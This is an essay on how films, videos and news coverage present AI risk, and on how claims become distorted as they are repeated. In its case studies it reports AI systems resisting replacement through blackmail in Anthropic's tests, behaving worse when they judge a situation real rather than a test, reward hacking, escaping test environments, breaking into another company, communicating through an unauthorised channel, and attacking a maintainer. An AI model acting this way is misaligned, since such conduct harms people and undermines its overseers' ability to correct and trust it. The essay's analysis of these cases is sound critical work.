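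Valerie Veatch chose different speakers for *Ghost in the Machine*, which also premiered at Sundance in January and reached PBS and YouTube in the autumn. Random Lengths News, a Californian community newspaper, summarises her argument. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s while trying to raise money for a summer study. The science writer Angela Saini says the idea that intelligence can be measured came out of the eugenics movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. William Shockley, often called the godfather of Silicon Valley, proposed paying people to be sterilised. Veatch connects this history to a belief in Silicon Valley that a class of male geniuses should lead everyone else. The journalist David Gerard adds that investors with too much money moved from one bubble to the next until they reached AI. On this account, frightening talk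 such as Musk's 2014 remark about "summoning the demon" helps to sell AI.

Much of this history is accurate, and few viewers will know it. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. The argument for existential risk doesn't require intelligence to be a single measurable quantity, since an AI system that can break into computers is dangerous whether or not IQ tests are valid. Musk is also an awkward example, because he made the remark more than a year before he helped found OpenAI.

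Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* relies on scientists, programmers and entrepreneurs who helped to create AI and then changed their minds about it. It begins with Geoffrey Hinton, who says his main mission now is to warn people. Weitzman suggests that the people who made AI may be scarier than the technology. Converts are persuasive because they seem to be speaking against their own life's work. But if a director selects people for having changed their minds, the film can't show how common such changes are. Viewers could easily conclude that the founders of modern AI have turned against it, although Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has not.

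| Film | Main speakers | What the dispute seems to be about | What viewers may assume without noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Doc* | Alarmed experts, enthusiasts, company heads | Whether very powerful AI will be wonderful or terrible | Very powerful AI is coming |
| *Ghost in the Machine* | Critics, historians and journalists | Who profits from the idea of machine intelligence | Warnings of catastrophe are sales talk |
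| *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* | Creators of AI who changed their minds | Whether the creators can undo what they started | The creators know best how dangerous it is |

A viewer who saw only one of these films would probably misjudge what the argument is about. Even reviewers have trouble telling the positions apart. Nonfics, for example, lists *Ghost in the Machine* among the films that focus only on doom, although Veatch considers talk of doom hype.

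A film that alternates between people who predict catastrophe and people who predict utopia is likely to leave out or cut short anyone with a view in between. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5 per cent, is one such view, and someone who holds it makes a dull interviewee. It would help to list the main positions first and then find a good speaker for each. Captions could also state each speaker's interest in the outcome, such as Altman's as chief executive of OpenAI.

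### The order of fear and hope

Roher starts with the alarmed experts, whose fears range from lost jobs to extinction. He then looks for reasons to be hopeful and finds people who promise cures for diseases and a life without work. He turns next to critics who worry about present harms, and then to the company heads. Roher acknowledges on screen that his film has swung like a pendulum.

This order follows what many people go through when they first read about the subject, which helps to hold their attention. But the speakers don't answer one another. "AI will cure diseases" doesn't answer "developers can't control it", because both may be true. After hearing both sides, a viewer may simply average them and decide that things will be all right. If Roher had put the alarmed experts' best argument to the optimists, viewers could have judged the reply.

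The order also matters more on Netflix than in a cinema, because cinema audiences usually stay to the end, while people at home often stop early. Anyone who stops watching *The AI Doc* after half an hour will have seen mostly the frightening part. A director who expects many viewers to watch at home could show someone disagreeing with the first alarming claim within a few minutes of it.

### How much to explain, and how accurately

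According to Nonfics, the film spends a long time explaining AI without going very deep, and anyone already interested in the subject would learn little. This may have been the right choice for a general audience, but several of the explanations reviewers describe are incomplete or easy to misunderstand.

According to itzine, the film presents a large language model as a complex recogniser of patterns. This description is accurate but incomplete. These models first learn to predict text from patterns in a huge amount of writing, and are later trained on scored tasks, which can teach an agent to cheat. Viewers who know only about the first stage will find it hard to see why such a system would break into another company.

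Tallerico explains artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly the point at which AI no longer needs us and can operate on its own. Most researchers use the term for AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks, and such an AI could still depend entirely on people to keep it running. The mistake may be his own, but he is a professional critic who had just watched the film closely, so other viewers probably came away with the same idea.

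One interviewee says that AGI might regard humans as we regard ants. We mostly leave ants alone, but we destroy whole colonies when we build a road. Like calling AI a new species, the analogy shows the danger of indifference but assumes much of what the speaker has to prove. Here it assumes that AI will be as far above us as we are above ants. Tallerico also describes this AI as "sentient", which the argument doesn't require.

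The film's most concrete example is an AI system that resorted to blackmail. Silverstein writes that it did so because it "feared" being replaced, and Tallerico writes that it wanted to keep itself alive. The behaviour was real, but it happened in an experiment where Anthropic's researchers had invented the company and its staff, and had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. Nobody knows whether it feared anything. The claim that it did may have come from the film or from the reviewers, but either way, a caption saying "Test scenario with fictional people" would have prevented the worst misunderstanding.

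The line reviewers remember best shows how quickly a claim can change when it is repeated. According to Tallerico, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises the technology industry, says he has friends working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. Nonfics describes an interviewee predicting that children born today won't get that far. Unless two people in the film said nearly the same thing, a second-hand report of some people's fears became a flat prediction. An editor who wants to keep such a line could follow it with one of the friends explaining why they think so.

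thezvi considers the film's case for extinction risk simplified but right in essence, although he would have put less emphasis on weapons and physical destruction. Those images make it easier to picture how AI could kill people, but they may also lead viewers to think of someone misusing AI instead of developers losing control of it. The optimists' claims get no firmer support. One interviewee promises full control of the planet's climate, and another suggests that by the 2030s we could all have AI chips in our brains.

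Audiences can no longer be sure what is real. Some people who watched 80,000 Hours' online videos, for example, guessed that the presenter was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect. To address this problem, Veatch stamped "NOT AI" in a corner of most of her footage.

### How to end

Roher chose to end his film with a call for people to help shape the future, though he could have ended on shots of babies. Tallerico took the message to be that everyone should talk about AI more and press those in power for guardrails. The Nonfics reviewer took it as the usual "do your part" and found it a little anticlimactic.

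Telling frightened viewers to "talk about it more" gives them little to do, and the Center for Humane Technology has tried to offer them more. Its page for viewers has a discussion guide, a policy roadmap with seven principles and a movement to join. On the day the film reached Netflix, the centre asked readers of *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) to share it with five people and create "massive public pressure". Three of the centre's co-founders appear in the film. According to LiFO's summary, AP described the makers' goal as explaining AI quickly and clearly without openly taking sides, but a campaign is now using their work to mobilise people. Schools that use the centre's guide should know that it was written by an organisation campaigning around the film.

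Makers of online videos can ask viewers for something much more specific. The YouTube channel Siliconversations devoted a whole video to persuading viewers to email their representatives, using a tool made by ControlAI. Some 80,000 views produced more than 2,000 emails, or about one for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with the animation channel Rational Animations on a video that drew 1.4 million views but reportedly produced fewer emails, or less than one for every 700 views. Asking for one thing throughout a video probably gets more emails sent than putting a link in the description, though Siliconversations may simply have keener viewers.

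### Keeping up with events

One interviewee in *The AI Doc* predicts that any examples in the film will look clumsy by the time it comes out. Focus Features bought the rights in October 2024. The film premiered at Sundance on 27 January 2026, opened in American cinemas on 27 March, and reached the streaming service Peacock on 15 May. *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’ Sets September Netflix Release* (Moore, 2026) gives its US Netflix release date as 15 September, nearly two years after the rights were sold.

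The break-in at Hugging Face happened between the Peacock and Netflix releases. Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026), from a Romanian broadcaster, notes that by September AI models had escaped test environments and Amodei had publicly called for more caution. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had declared that AGI was here, but the film treats it as hypothetical. In October, Roher sounded less optimistic than the label "apocaloptimist" suggests, telling Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and was struggling to compartmentalise what he had learned.

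These events made the alarmed speakers look prophetic, but events can also make a film look outdated. *Ghost in the Machine* premiered months before the break-in and first aired on television a few months after it. Even the favourable review in Random Lengths News opens by quoting Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, insisting that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt".

Some material lasts longer than the rest. The boat-racing game is a decade old and is still a good example of reward hacking, while a demonstration of the newest chatbot may look quaint within months. A director can build the film around arguments and people, and keep claims about the latest models in narration or title cards, which are cheap to replace. Every interview should have its date on screen, so that viewers know, for example, that Amodei was speaking before he called for a slower pace. A distributor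 can also add a short dated card before each new release. On YouTube, creators can't replace a video without losing its address and view count, but they can pin a correction above the comments and make another video.

### Reviews and audiences

Most critics liked *The AI Doc*, though few seem to have loved it. The review site Rotten Tomatoes counted 86 per cent of 57 reviews as positive. Metacritic, which averages how favourable each review is, gave the film 65 out of 100 from ten reviews.

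thezvi notes that it won praise both from people who fear extinction and from those who want faster AI development. He thinks this is because each side got what it most wanted, and because they agree about more than one might expect. Critics outside both camps were less satisfied. Tallerico wanted Roher to ask who would actually get the digital doctors and tutors that the optimists promise, and thought the film gave too little time to harms that are already happening. Professors who discussed the film after a screening in May welcomed its range of voices, but according to Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026), they also thought it amplified hype and anxiety that benefit AI companies.

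Few people saw it in cinemas. According to The Numbers, which tracks box-office takings, it earned $646,020 in 786 cinemas on its opening weekend and $1,271,825 in its first two weeks. If tickets cost $11 or $12, about 110,000 people saw it in those two weeks, and each cinema had roughly 70 viewers over the opening weekend. The Center for Humane Technology says that hundreds of millions of people can now see the film on streaming services, but that figure includes everyone with access, whether or not they have watched it.

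If all 110,000 viewers stayed for the full 104 minutes, they watched about 11 million minutes in total. A single YouTube video on a similar subject has had more than seven times as much watch time.

### Online video

That video comes from AI in Context, a channel that 80,000 Hours (2025) started in 2025. It tells the story of *AI 2027*, a written scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI speeds up its own development to the point where people may lose control. By December 2025 the video had 1.4 million hours of watch time and about 8.9 million views, though the team had expected 15,000 to 50,000. A second video, about Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million views.

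The team credits the topic, cinematic production, a likeable presenter who knows the subject, and a story that people keep watching to see how it ends. It also kept testing titles and thumbnails after release. The first video took nine weeks to make and the second eleven, with scripts changing until the last minute. This schedule lets the makers respond to news that a feature film would miss.

A viewer can follow every event in a scenario without learning why anyone thinks it is likely. One critic objected that the *AI 2027* video didn't make an argument, and some commenters called it speculative or alarmist. The title also includes a year, so the video will look old in January 2028 whatever happens.

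Other channels use different formats. Rob Miles mostly talks to the camera and explains one technical idea at a time. He has been making videos for about ten years, including many for the computer science channel Computerphile, whose viewers tend to be young and interested in science. Drew Spartz's channel Species uses dramatic storytelling for a broader audience and earns money from advertising. Rational Animations makes expensive cartoons. Michaël Trazzi posts interview clips on TikTok, where many viewers come across AI safety without looking for it.

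Fiction films can be cheap to make. Trazzi believes Suzy Shepherd spent less than $20,000 in cash on her 27-minute film *Writing Doom*, which had been viewed over half a million times by September 2025.

### What a minute of attention costs

A *viewer-minute* is one minute of a film or video watched by one person. Mox, a San Francisco work and events space, estimates that a dollar spent on AI safety video buys about 120 viewer-minutes, or two hours of viewing. Mox uses the figure to advertise a fellowship for video creators, so it has an incentive to give a high estimate.

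The analysis behind it appears to be the one in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund published in September 2025. Manifund had helped fund AI safety videos. Abramovitch and Chen multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watched, then divided the total by the videos' cost. They assumed that people watched a third of each video where creators didn't supply their own data.

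The *AI 2027* video makes a good worked example because 80,000 Hours published its own figures:

1,400,000 hours × 60 = 84 million viewer-minutes

84 million ÷ $160,000 = 525 viewer-minutes per dollar.

The same calculation for the MechaHitler video gives about 144 per dollar, although the same team made it and spent only slightly more. One success is therefore a poor guide to what the next video will achieve. Of the $160,000 in the first calculation, $110,000 is the value that 80,000 Hours put on its staff's time. Abramovitch valued that time at about $75,000, which would raise the result to roughly 670, and leaving it out would give about 1,700.

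Abramovitch compares such figures with the cost of buying attention. Promoting an existing video on YouTube gets about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement gets about the same. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would get 10. If Mox's figure of 120 is right, making videos gets more than ten times as many viewer-minutes per dollar as any of these.

However, it may not be right for the next dollar. Abramovitch calculated averages for channels that people had heard of, which leaves out channels that failed early. Suppose a donor gives ten creators $100,000 each. One makes a hit that gets 60 million viewer-minutes, and the other nine get a million each. The hit got 600 viewer-minutes per dollar, but the donor's average across all ten creators was 69.

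The data can also be badly wrong. Abramovitch first put Miles's costs at $1 million, assuming $100,000 a year for ten years, and the time people spent watching his videos at 31.6 million minutes. In the comments on *Early work on ”GiveWell for AI Safety”*, a copy of the analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, Miles posted corrections that greatly change the result.

| Assumptions about Rob Miles | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar |
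|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's first estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 |
| Miles's own data for his channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 |
| Adding an estimate for Computerphile | 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 |
| Counting only the grants he received | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 |

The last row is too favorable to Miles, because it counts most of his working time as free and leaves out Computerphile's spending. But the estimates for this one well-known creator range from 32 to 479, which suggests that small differences between channels mean very little.

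Another difficulty is that Abramovitch subtracts advertising income from the cost, so a podcast that cost $750,000 and earned $500,000 counts as having cost $250,000. If it earned $749,000 instead, it would count as having cost $1,000 and appear 250 times as efficient, even with the same audience watching the same programmes. The efficiency figure is meaningless once a channel breaks even, because the net cost is then zero or negative.

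### Weighting for audience and quality

Abramovitch multiplies viewer-minutes by three weights. The first is for the audience, because a minute watched by a senator might matter more than one watched by a teenager. A weight of 1 means a random person from anywhere in the world. The second is for how well the video conveys an important message, where 1 means an average Rob Miles video. The third is for how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants to say, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite.

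In this invented example, the first two weights are similar to ones Abramovitch used, and the third is 1 throughout.

| | Story film | Technical explainer | Short clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Minutes watched per view | 9 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Cost | $60,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Viewer-minutes per dollar** | **150** | **80** | **250** |
| Audience weight | 4 | 12 | 2 |
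| Message weight | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted minutes per dollar** | **300** | **960** | **50** |

The clips rank first and the explainer last before weighting, and the weights reverse that order. Ranking by views alone would put the clips even further ahead than the unweighted ranking does, at 500 views per dollar compared with 17 for the film and 10 for the explainer.

All of this depends on who picks the weights. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a high weight partly because he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone thought of Miles first. But he had asked mostly people at Mox and another San Francisco gathering, who were likely to know the field already, and Miles had been in it longer than anyone else. Still, three people told Abramovitch they work in AI safety because of Miles, an influence that view counts don't measure.

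Trazzi objected to a combined weight of 0.1 for his TikTok clips and proposed about 1, arguing that most of the viewing came from clips lasting several minutes and from adults in rich countries. He was not neutral, but neither weight is based on a measurement. With his weight, the clips in the example would score 250, almost as much as the film. 80,000 Hours is even less certain, and thinks an hour of video might be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. For the *AI 2027* video, the equivalent of one reading hour would then cost between 34 cents and $34.

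The third weight raises a different problem because it measures whether the scorer agrees with the film. Someone who fears extinction from AI would presumably give *Ghost in the Machine* a negative weight. Each viewer who learned about the origins of intelligence testing from the film would then lower its score, and a balanced film would score lower than a one-sided film that the scorer agreed with. This might suit a campaign, but it makes the score useless for judging whether a film informed anyone.

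### Why minutes watched aren't understanding

The calculation treats one person watching for an hour as equal to 60 people watching for a minute each. An hour may be long enough to explain alignment, while a minute is barely enough to mention it. But the first minute may matter most to someone who has never heard of the subject. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, even though the hour produces more viewer-minutes. Abramovitch wasn't sure, but would prefer the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it.

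Average watch time also doesn't show which parts of a video people saw. Viewers of the *AI 2027* video watched 29 per cent of it on average, or a little over nine minutes, and the advice on what to do comes at the end. If a video makes an argument in four steps and most people leave after the second, total watch time doesn't show that they missed the rest. It also doesn't distinguish 100 newcomers from one fan who watches 100 videos, or an attentive viewer from one who is cooking dinner.

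The main problem with counting viewer-minutes is that a false explanation counts as much as a true one. A video that persuaded a million people that an AI had blackmailed a real chief executive out of fear would earn as many viewer-minutes as one that described the experiment correctly, and perhaps more. 80,000 Hours admits that it doesn't know whether its videos change what people do. It could cheaply find out what they teach by asking a few hundred viewers why anyone expects the scenario they watched to happen.

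## Checking a claim for sensationalism and distortion

Many false explanations of AI start as accurate ones and change as people repeat them. *Distortion* is a change in a claim's meaning as it passes from its source to the public, whether the change exaggerates or understates the risk. A reader can find it by comparing the original statement with the published one and looking for the step at which the meaning changed. Journalists and headline writers are often responsible, but sometimes a company's press office or the expert who made the claim changed it first.

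### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

In *Deal or No Deal?* (June 2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues described training chatbots to haggle over books, hats and balls. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One bot then practised against another and earned a reward that depended on the deal it struck. Nothing in the reward favoured good English, and when both bots kept learning, their messages drifted away from it. So the researchers let only one of the two learn, and regularly went back to training it on human dialogue. They mention the problem in passing, as "divergence from human language".

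The first change came in *Deal or no deal*, Facebook's own post about the research, which added the clause "as the agents developed their own language for negotiating" to the same sentence. The addition is defensible because the bots' odd messages did carry meaning. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that a bot might repeat a word five times to ask for five of something. But that is closer to shorthand than to what most people would call a language.

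TheWrap's *Facebook Project's Artificial Intelligence Rivals Human Dealmakers* then reported that researchers "had to pause the experiment", when they had changed the bots' training. The claim of a shutdown came later, and Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI*, traced its spread for the Indian fact-checkers BOOM. On 14 July the website Co.Design published some of the bots' gibberish and correctly reported that Facebook had decided to make the bots use English. Two weeks later Inquisitr used the gibberish in a story that recalled *The Terminator*. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, and the news agency IANS cited Tech Times. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* said Facebook had reportedly acted because "things got out of hand", days after Elon Musk disparaged Mark Zuckerberg's understanding of AI. Facebook had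 published the research nearly six weeks before Musk's remark.

Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". The Independent has since added a note to *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) explaining that the researchers had not been afraid of the results, but it still reports in the headline that the robots were shut down. The note also describes the experiment as abandoned, although the researchers had finished it and published the results.

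### The "rogue drone", 2023

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. He described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a person's approval for each attack. In his account, when the operator refused approval, the drone killed the operator. After training taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it.

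The society published the story in its highlights of the summit, and Willison (2023) copied the wording, in which "one simulated test saw" the drone turn on its operator. Vice then published *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* on 1 June. That evening Vice put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no real person had died. Soon after midnight it added the Air Force's denial that any such simulation had taken place. In the morning it reported that Hamilton now said he "misspoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

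In this case the claim changed before any journalist reported it. The society quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", so a reporter could quote him accurately and still mislead readers. The Air Force's explanation that his comments were taken out of context is hard to reconcile with those words. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) is suitably careful. Full Fact could not check which simulations the Air Force had run or find out who had devised the thought experiment, but it concluded that no evidence remained for the original story.

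A sceptical editor had reasons to wait before publishing Hamilton's story. It gave no date, system name or number of test runs, and it was as neat as a fable. Vice asked two Air Force units for comment but published before they replied. Some outlets kept the exciting version even after the denial. *AI controlled military drone 'kills' its human operator in simulation test* (Harker, 2023), for example, reported the denial only beneath the headline.

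### Claude's blackmail, 2025

The source is the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Researchers asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails saying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In many runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values.

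In the same passage, Anthropic said that the researchers had designed the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. It also said that when Claude had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to people who could change the decision.

The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and TechCrunch's was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". Both articles mentioned the test further down, so neither had a factual error to correct. But the headlines changed the meaning by leaving out that the engineer was fictional, and TechCrunch's sounds as if real engineers had tried to switch off a real system and received threats.

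The 84 per cent figure is just as easy to misuse. It is the share of runs in which Claude chose blackmail in one scenario that researchers had built to provoke bad behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often Claude would blackmail an ordinary customer. A good short version would be: "In a test with a fictional company, Claude usually chose blackmail when its only alternative was to accept being replaced."

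*Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's follow-up study in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. Models from every company sometimes blackmailed someone or leaked secrets, so the behaviour was not peculiar to Claude. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. But Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in about 55 per cent of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. We can't be sure that what a model writes reflects what drives its behaviour, but we shouldn't assume that the model would behave better outside an artificial setting.

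### The "terrified" majority, 2026

Politico's September poll asked Americans how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 63 per cent chose "moderate" or a stronger answer. Politico itself was the first to simplify this result. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, its summary was that 63 per cent "say AI could destroy humanity one day". This leaves out how great people thought the risk was. Strictly, someone who thinks the risk is very low also believes that AI *could* destroy humanity.

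Two days later, the technology site Futurism published *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) with a picture of a skull. The article becomes more accurate as it goes on. The majority is "terrified" in the headline and has "some apocalyptic fears" in the opening sentence, while the next paragraph correctly reports at least a "moderate" chance. Futurism has apparently not corrected the headline.

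The question was about risk, and polls about feelings find much less terror. In YouGov's spring survey, 23 per cent picked "scared". Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a poll in which 10 per cent of voters described themselves as afraid or AI as dangerous, down from 16 per cent in 2023. Both polls may understate fear in mid-September, after a week of alarming warnings, but neither found anything close to a majority who were terrified.

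Other outlets made smaller changes to the same results. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17 per cent believe AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity", while Landymore wrote that they are almost certain it "could", a much weaker belief. The Express Tribune gave 26 per cent for the "moderate" answer, but Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report, gave a third. Cumhuriyet also understated the concern among Kamala Harris's voters. It dropped "at least", so 70 per cent of them appeared to call the risk moderate, when many had called it significant or almost certain.

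### Five recurring changes

The same few distortions recur, and a single word can introduce any of them. An editor who knows them can check for each one.

| Change | What the source supports | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| A condition is dropped | Claude often chose blackmail when researchers left it only one alternative | "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" |
| A test or an idea becomes an event | An officer described an imaginary drone | "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue" |
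| A possibility becomes a forecast | 17 per cent chose "almost certain" for the risk that AI *could* destroy humanity | They believe AI "will almost certainly" do so |
| A verb gains intent | Two chatbots drifted away from English during training | The bots were "defying codes provided" (Gadgets 360) |
| A film robot illustrates software | A talk on the pros and cons of autonomous weapons | "Is Skynet here already?" |

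The Royal Aeronautical Society wrote the last of these itself, as Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023) points out. Skynet is the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* went on to describe the drone with a line from the films, "can't be bargained with". Such references give readers something familiar to picture, and some people already think in these terms. In Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*, a truck driver from Minnesota brings up *The Terminator* unprompted and adds, "People relate to that". But a metal skeleton with red eyes suggests that AI has a body and hates people, neither of which is part of the case researchers make, so readers would learn more from a screenshot of an agent's messages.

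Several of these changes occurred together in early 2026 coverage of Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post. Some agents appeared to ask for private channels, and reporters described them as plotting to escape human observation. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an investigator found two of the three most widely shared screenshots were linked to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Batra told Kahn that people "want to see agency" in behaviour with a mechanical explanation. He also noted that the models had probably been trained on the 2017 headlines about his own chatbots, so that distorted coverage may have contributed to the new story.

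### Where the exaggeration starts

The best-known research on this concerns health news. Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University (2014) collected 462 press releases that leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They checked whether each release or story claimed more than the paper did.

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that had it | Stories that had it when the release did | Stories that had it when the release didn't |
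|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was already in the press release, which the scientists had usually approved. This evidence is observational, so it doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may each be prone to overstate the same findings. But exaggerated releases were not clearly more likely to get coverage. In a later randomised trial with nine press offices, Adams and colleagues (2019) likewise found no sign that more careful wording reduced a release's coverage, so press officers apparently lose little by being accurate.

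AI companies have even more influence over the first version of a story, because they often publish results on their own websites without outside review. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton complained about this in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). Facebook was then advertising for an AI editor, and Lipton said company writers were producing material that had "the look and feel of journalism" but made little attempt to be objective. Facebook's extra clause about the bots' own language is a small example.

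Academic papers can exaggerate too. Nagendran and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 studies that compared AI with doctors at reading medical images. In 61 of them, the summary claimed that the AI did at least as well as the doctors, but only nine of the 81 had tested the AI on newly collected cases instead of old records.

Studies of AI news mostly measure its subjects and tone. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) found that nearly 60 per cent of AI articles in six British outlets were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2025) analysed 5,846 English-language articles from the year around ChatGPT's release. After the release, coverage grew tenfold, linked AI more closely with danger, and attributed different human qualities to it. These findings don't show that the coverage was exaggerated, since AI may have become more dangerous. To test for exaggeration,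 researchers would have to compare each article with its sources, as Sumner and colleagues did.

### Distortion towards reassurance

People who correct an alarming story can easily overcorrect. The Register was right that Facebook had not panicked, but it told readers that "a software bug was found and fixed". The paper describes no bug. The bots had learned what the reward encouraged, and it did not encourage them to use English. The episode is most useful as a harmless example of training that fails to produce the intended behavior, but readers of The Register's correction would not have learned this. Lipton's remark that the bots were no more sentient than "a bowl of noodles" is true but beside the point, because a system can do damage without being sentient.

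People can make the same mistake with the drone story. Hamilton's retraction removed one piece of evidence that AI systems work around the people supervising them, but it did not show that they never do. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible. Someone who cites the retraction to show that such fears are fictional is dismissing real cases, such as the boat that circled for points, because one story was false.

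The most common reassurance is "It was only a test." Sometimes this means that researchers arranged the circumstances, which readers need to know. It can also mean that nothing similar could happen outside a test, but that is a prediction and needs its own evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in a test, and the agents attacked a real company.

An incident loosely similar to the blackmail has also happened outside a test. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent, which then published a blog post attacking him. This wasn't blackmail, and outsiders couldn't be sure how much the agent's owner had steered the agent. But anyone who says that AI agents put pressure on people only in laboratory tests should mention this case.

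A related reassurance is that AI only imitates what people write. Kahn explains the agents' behavior on Moltbook this way, and he is probably right, because the agents were trained on plenty of science fiction and Reddit posts. But he adds that these agents could use software on people's computers, so the difference between plotting and imitating a plot "may become somewhat moot".

Reassuring evidence can also go out of date. Kahn argued in February that today's models learn mostly from human text and only a little from trial and error, but Batra warned him that this could change and that agents might then find private ways to communicate. Five months later, OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages through a channel nobody had authorised, although investigators could read the messages. An explainer who quoted only the first half of Kahn's article in August would have misled people even if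 the quotation was accurate. Similarly, a writer who cites the 2025 experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down as evidence of AI's limits today is presenting an old result as current. Alarming results go out of date too, for instance when a developer fixes the behaviour.

*False balance* means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence doesn't support them equally. The standard example is climate coverage. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) found that just over half of the articles they sampled from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002 gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, long after most climate scientists had come to blame human activity. The comparison with AI holds only in part, because AI researchers are divided over extinction, and a reporter who left out either side would mislead people. But nobody serious disputes that OpenAI's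 agents broke into another company's systems, so a report on the break-in doesn't need a sceptic to say that chatbots just predict the next word, though it may well need one to discuss what the break-in implies about future systems. An editor can avoid most false balance by asking which claim the two sides disagree about.

Headlines can understate poll findings as well as exaggerate them. The title of Jain's piece describes voters who left AI out of their top two issues as voters who "don't care". The text makes an intermediate claim, that they "don't rank it as an important issue".

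### A checklist, applied to one headline

On 8 October 2026, American outlets carried an Associated Press (AP) report on a new poll by AP and the research centre NORC. This example uses the Scripps News version, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The questions on the left can be asked of any claim about AI, alarming or reassuring, and the answers on the right are for this headline.

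| Before publication, ask | This headline |
|---|---|
| Does the original support the claim? | Yes. 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". |
| Did it happen in real use, in a test or in someone's imagination? | It is a poll, so it shows what people think, not how fast AI is developing. "Think" makes this clear. |
| Which condition would change the meaning if it were missing? | None for Americans as a whole. But the share is about three-quarters among Democrats and only about half among Republicans, which belongs in the article. |
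| Has "could" become "will", or "some" become "most"? | No. 64 per cent is most, and nobody had to add a mild answer to a strong one to reach it. |
| Does a verb add a feeling or a motive? | No. "Fear" would have added one. |
| Does the picture show the subject? | A data centre or a person at work would suit it. A film robot would suggest that the poll was about killer machines. |
| How old is the evidence, and has anything changed since? | It was new on the day. Anyone who uses it later should give the month. |

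The headline passes the check, although it leaves out why people think AI is moving too fast. The truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator* said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving lorries. A campaigner who cited the 64 per cent figure as proof that Americans fear losing control of AI would be adding a reason respondents weren't asked to give.

The same poll has a better figure for that purpose. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. Daily Sabah's headline used this figure and was also accurate, but the figure doesn't show that eight in ten expect humans to lose control of AI. People can think it very important to prevent something without expecting it to happen.

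## Fear, distraction, polarisation and lost trust

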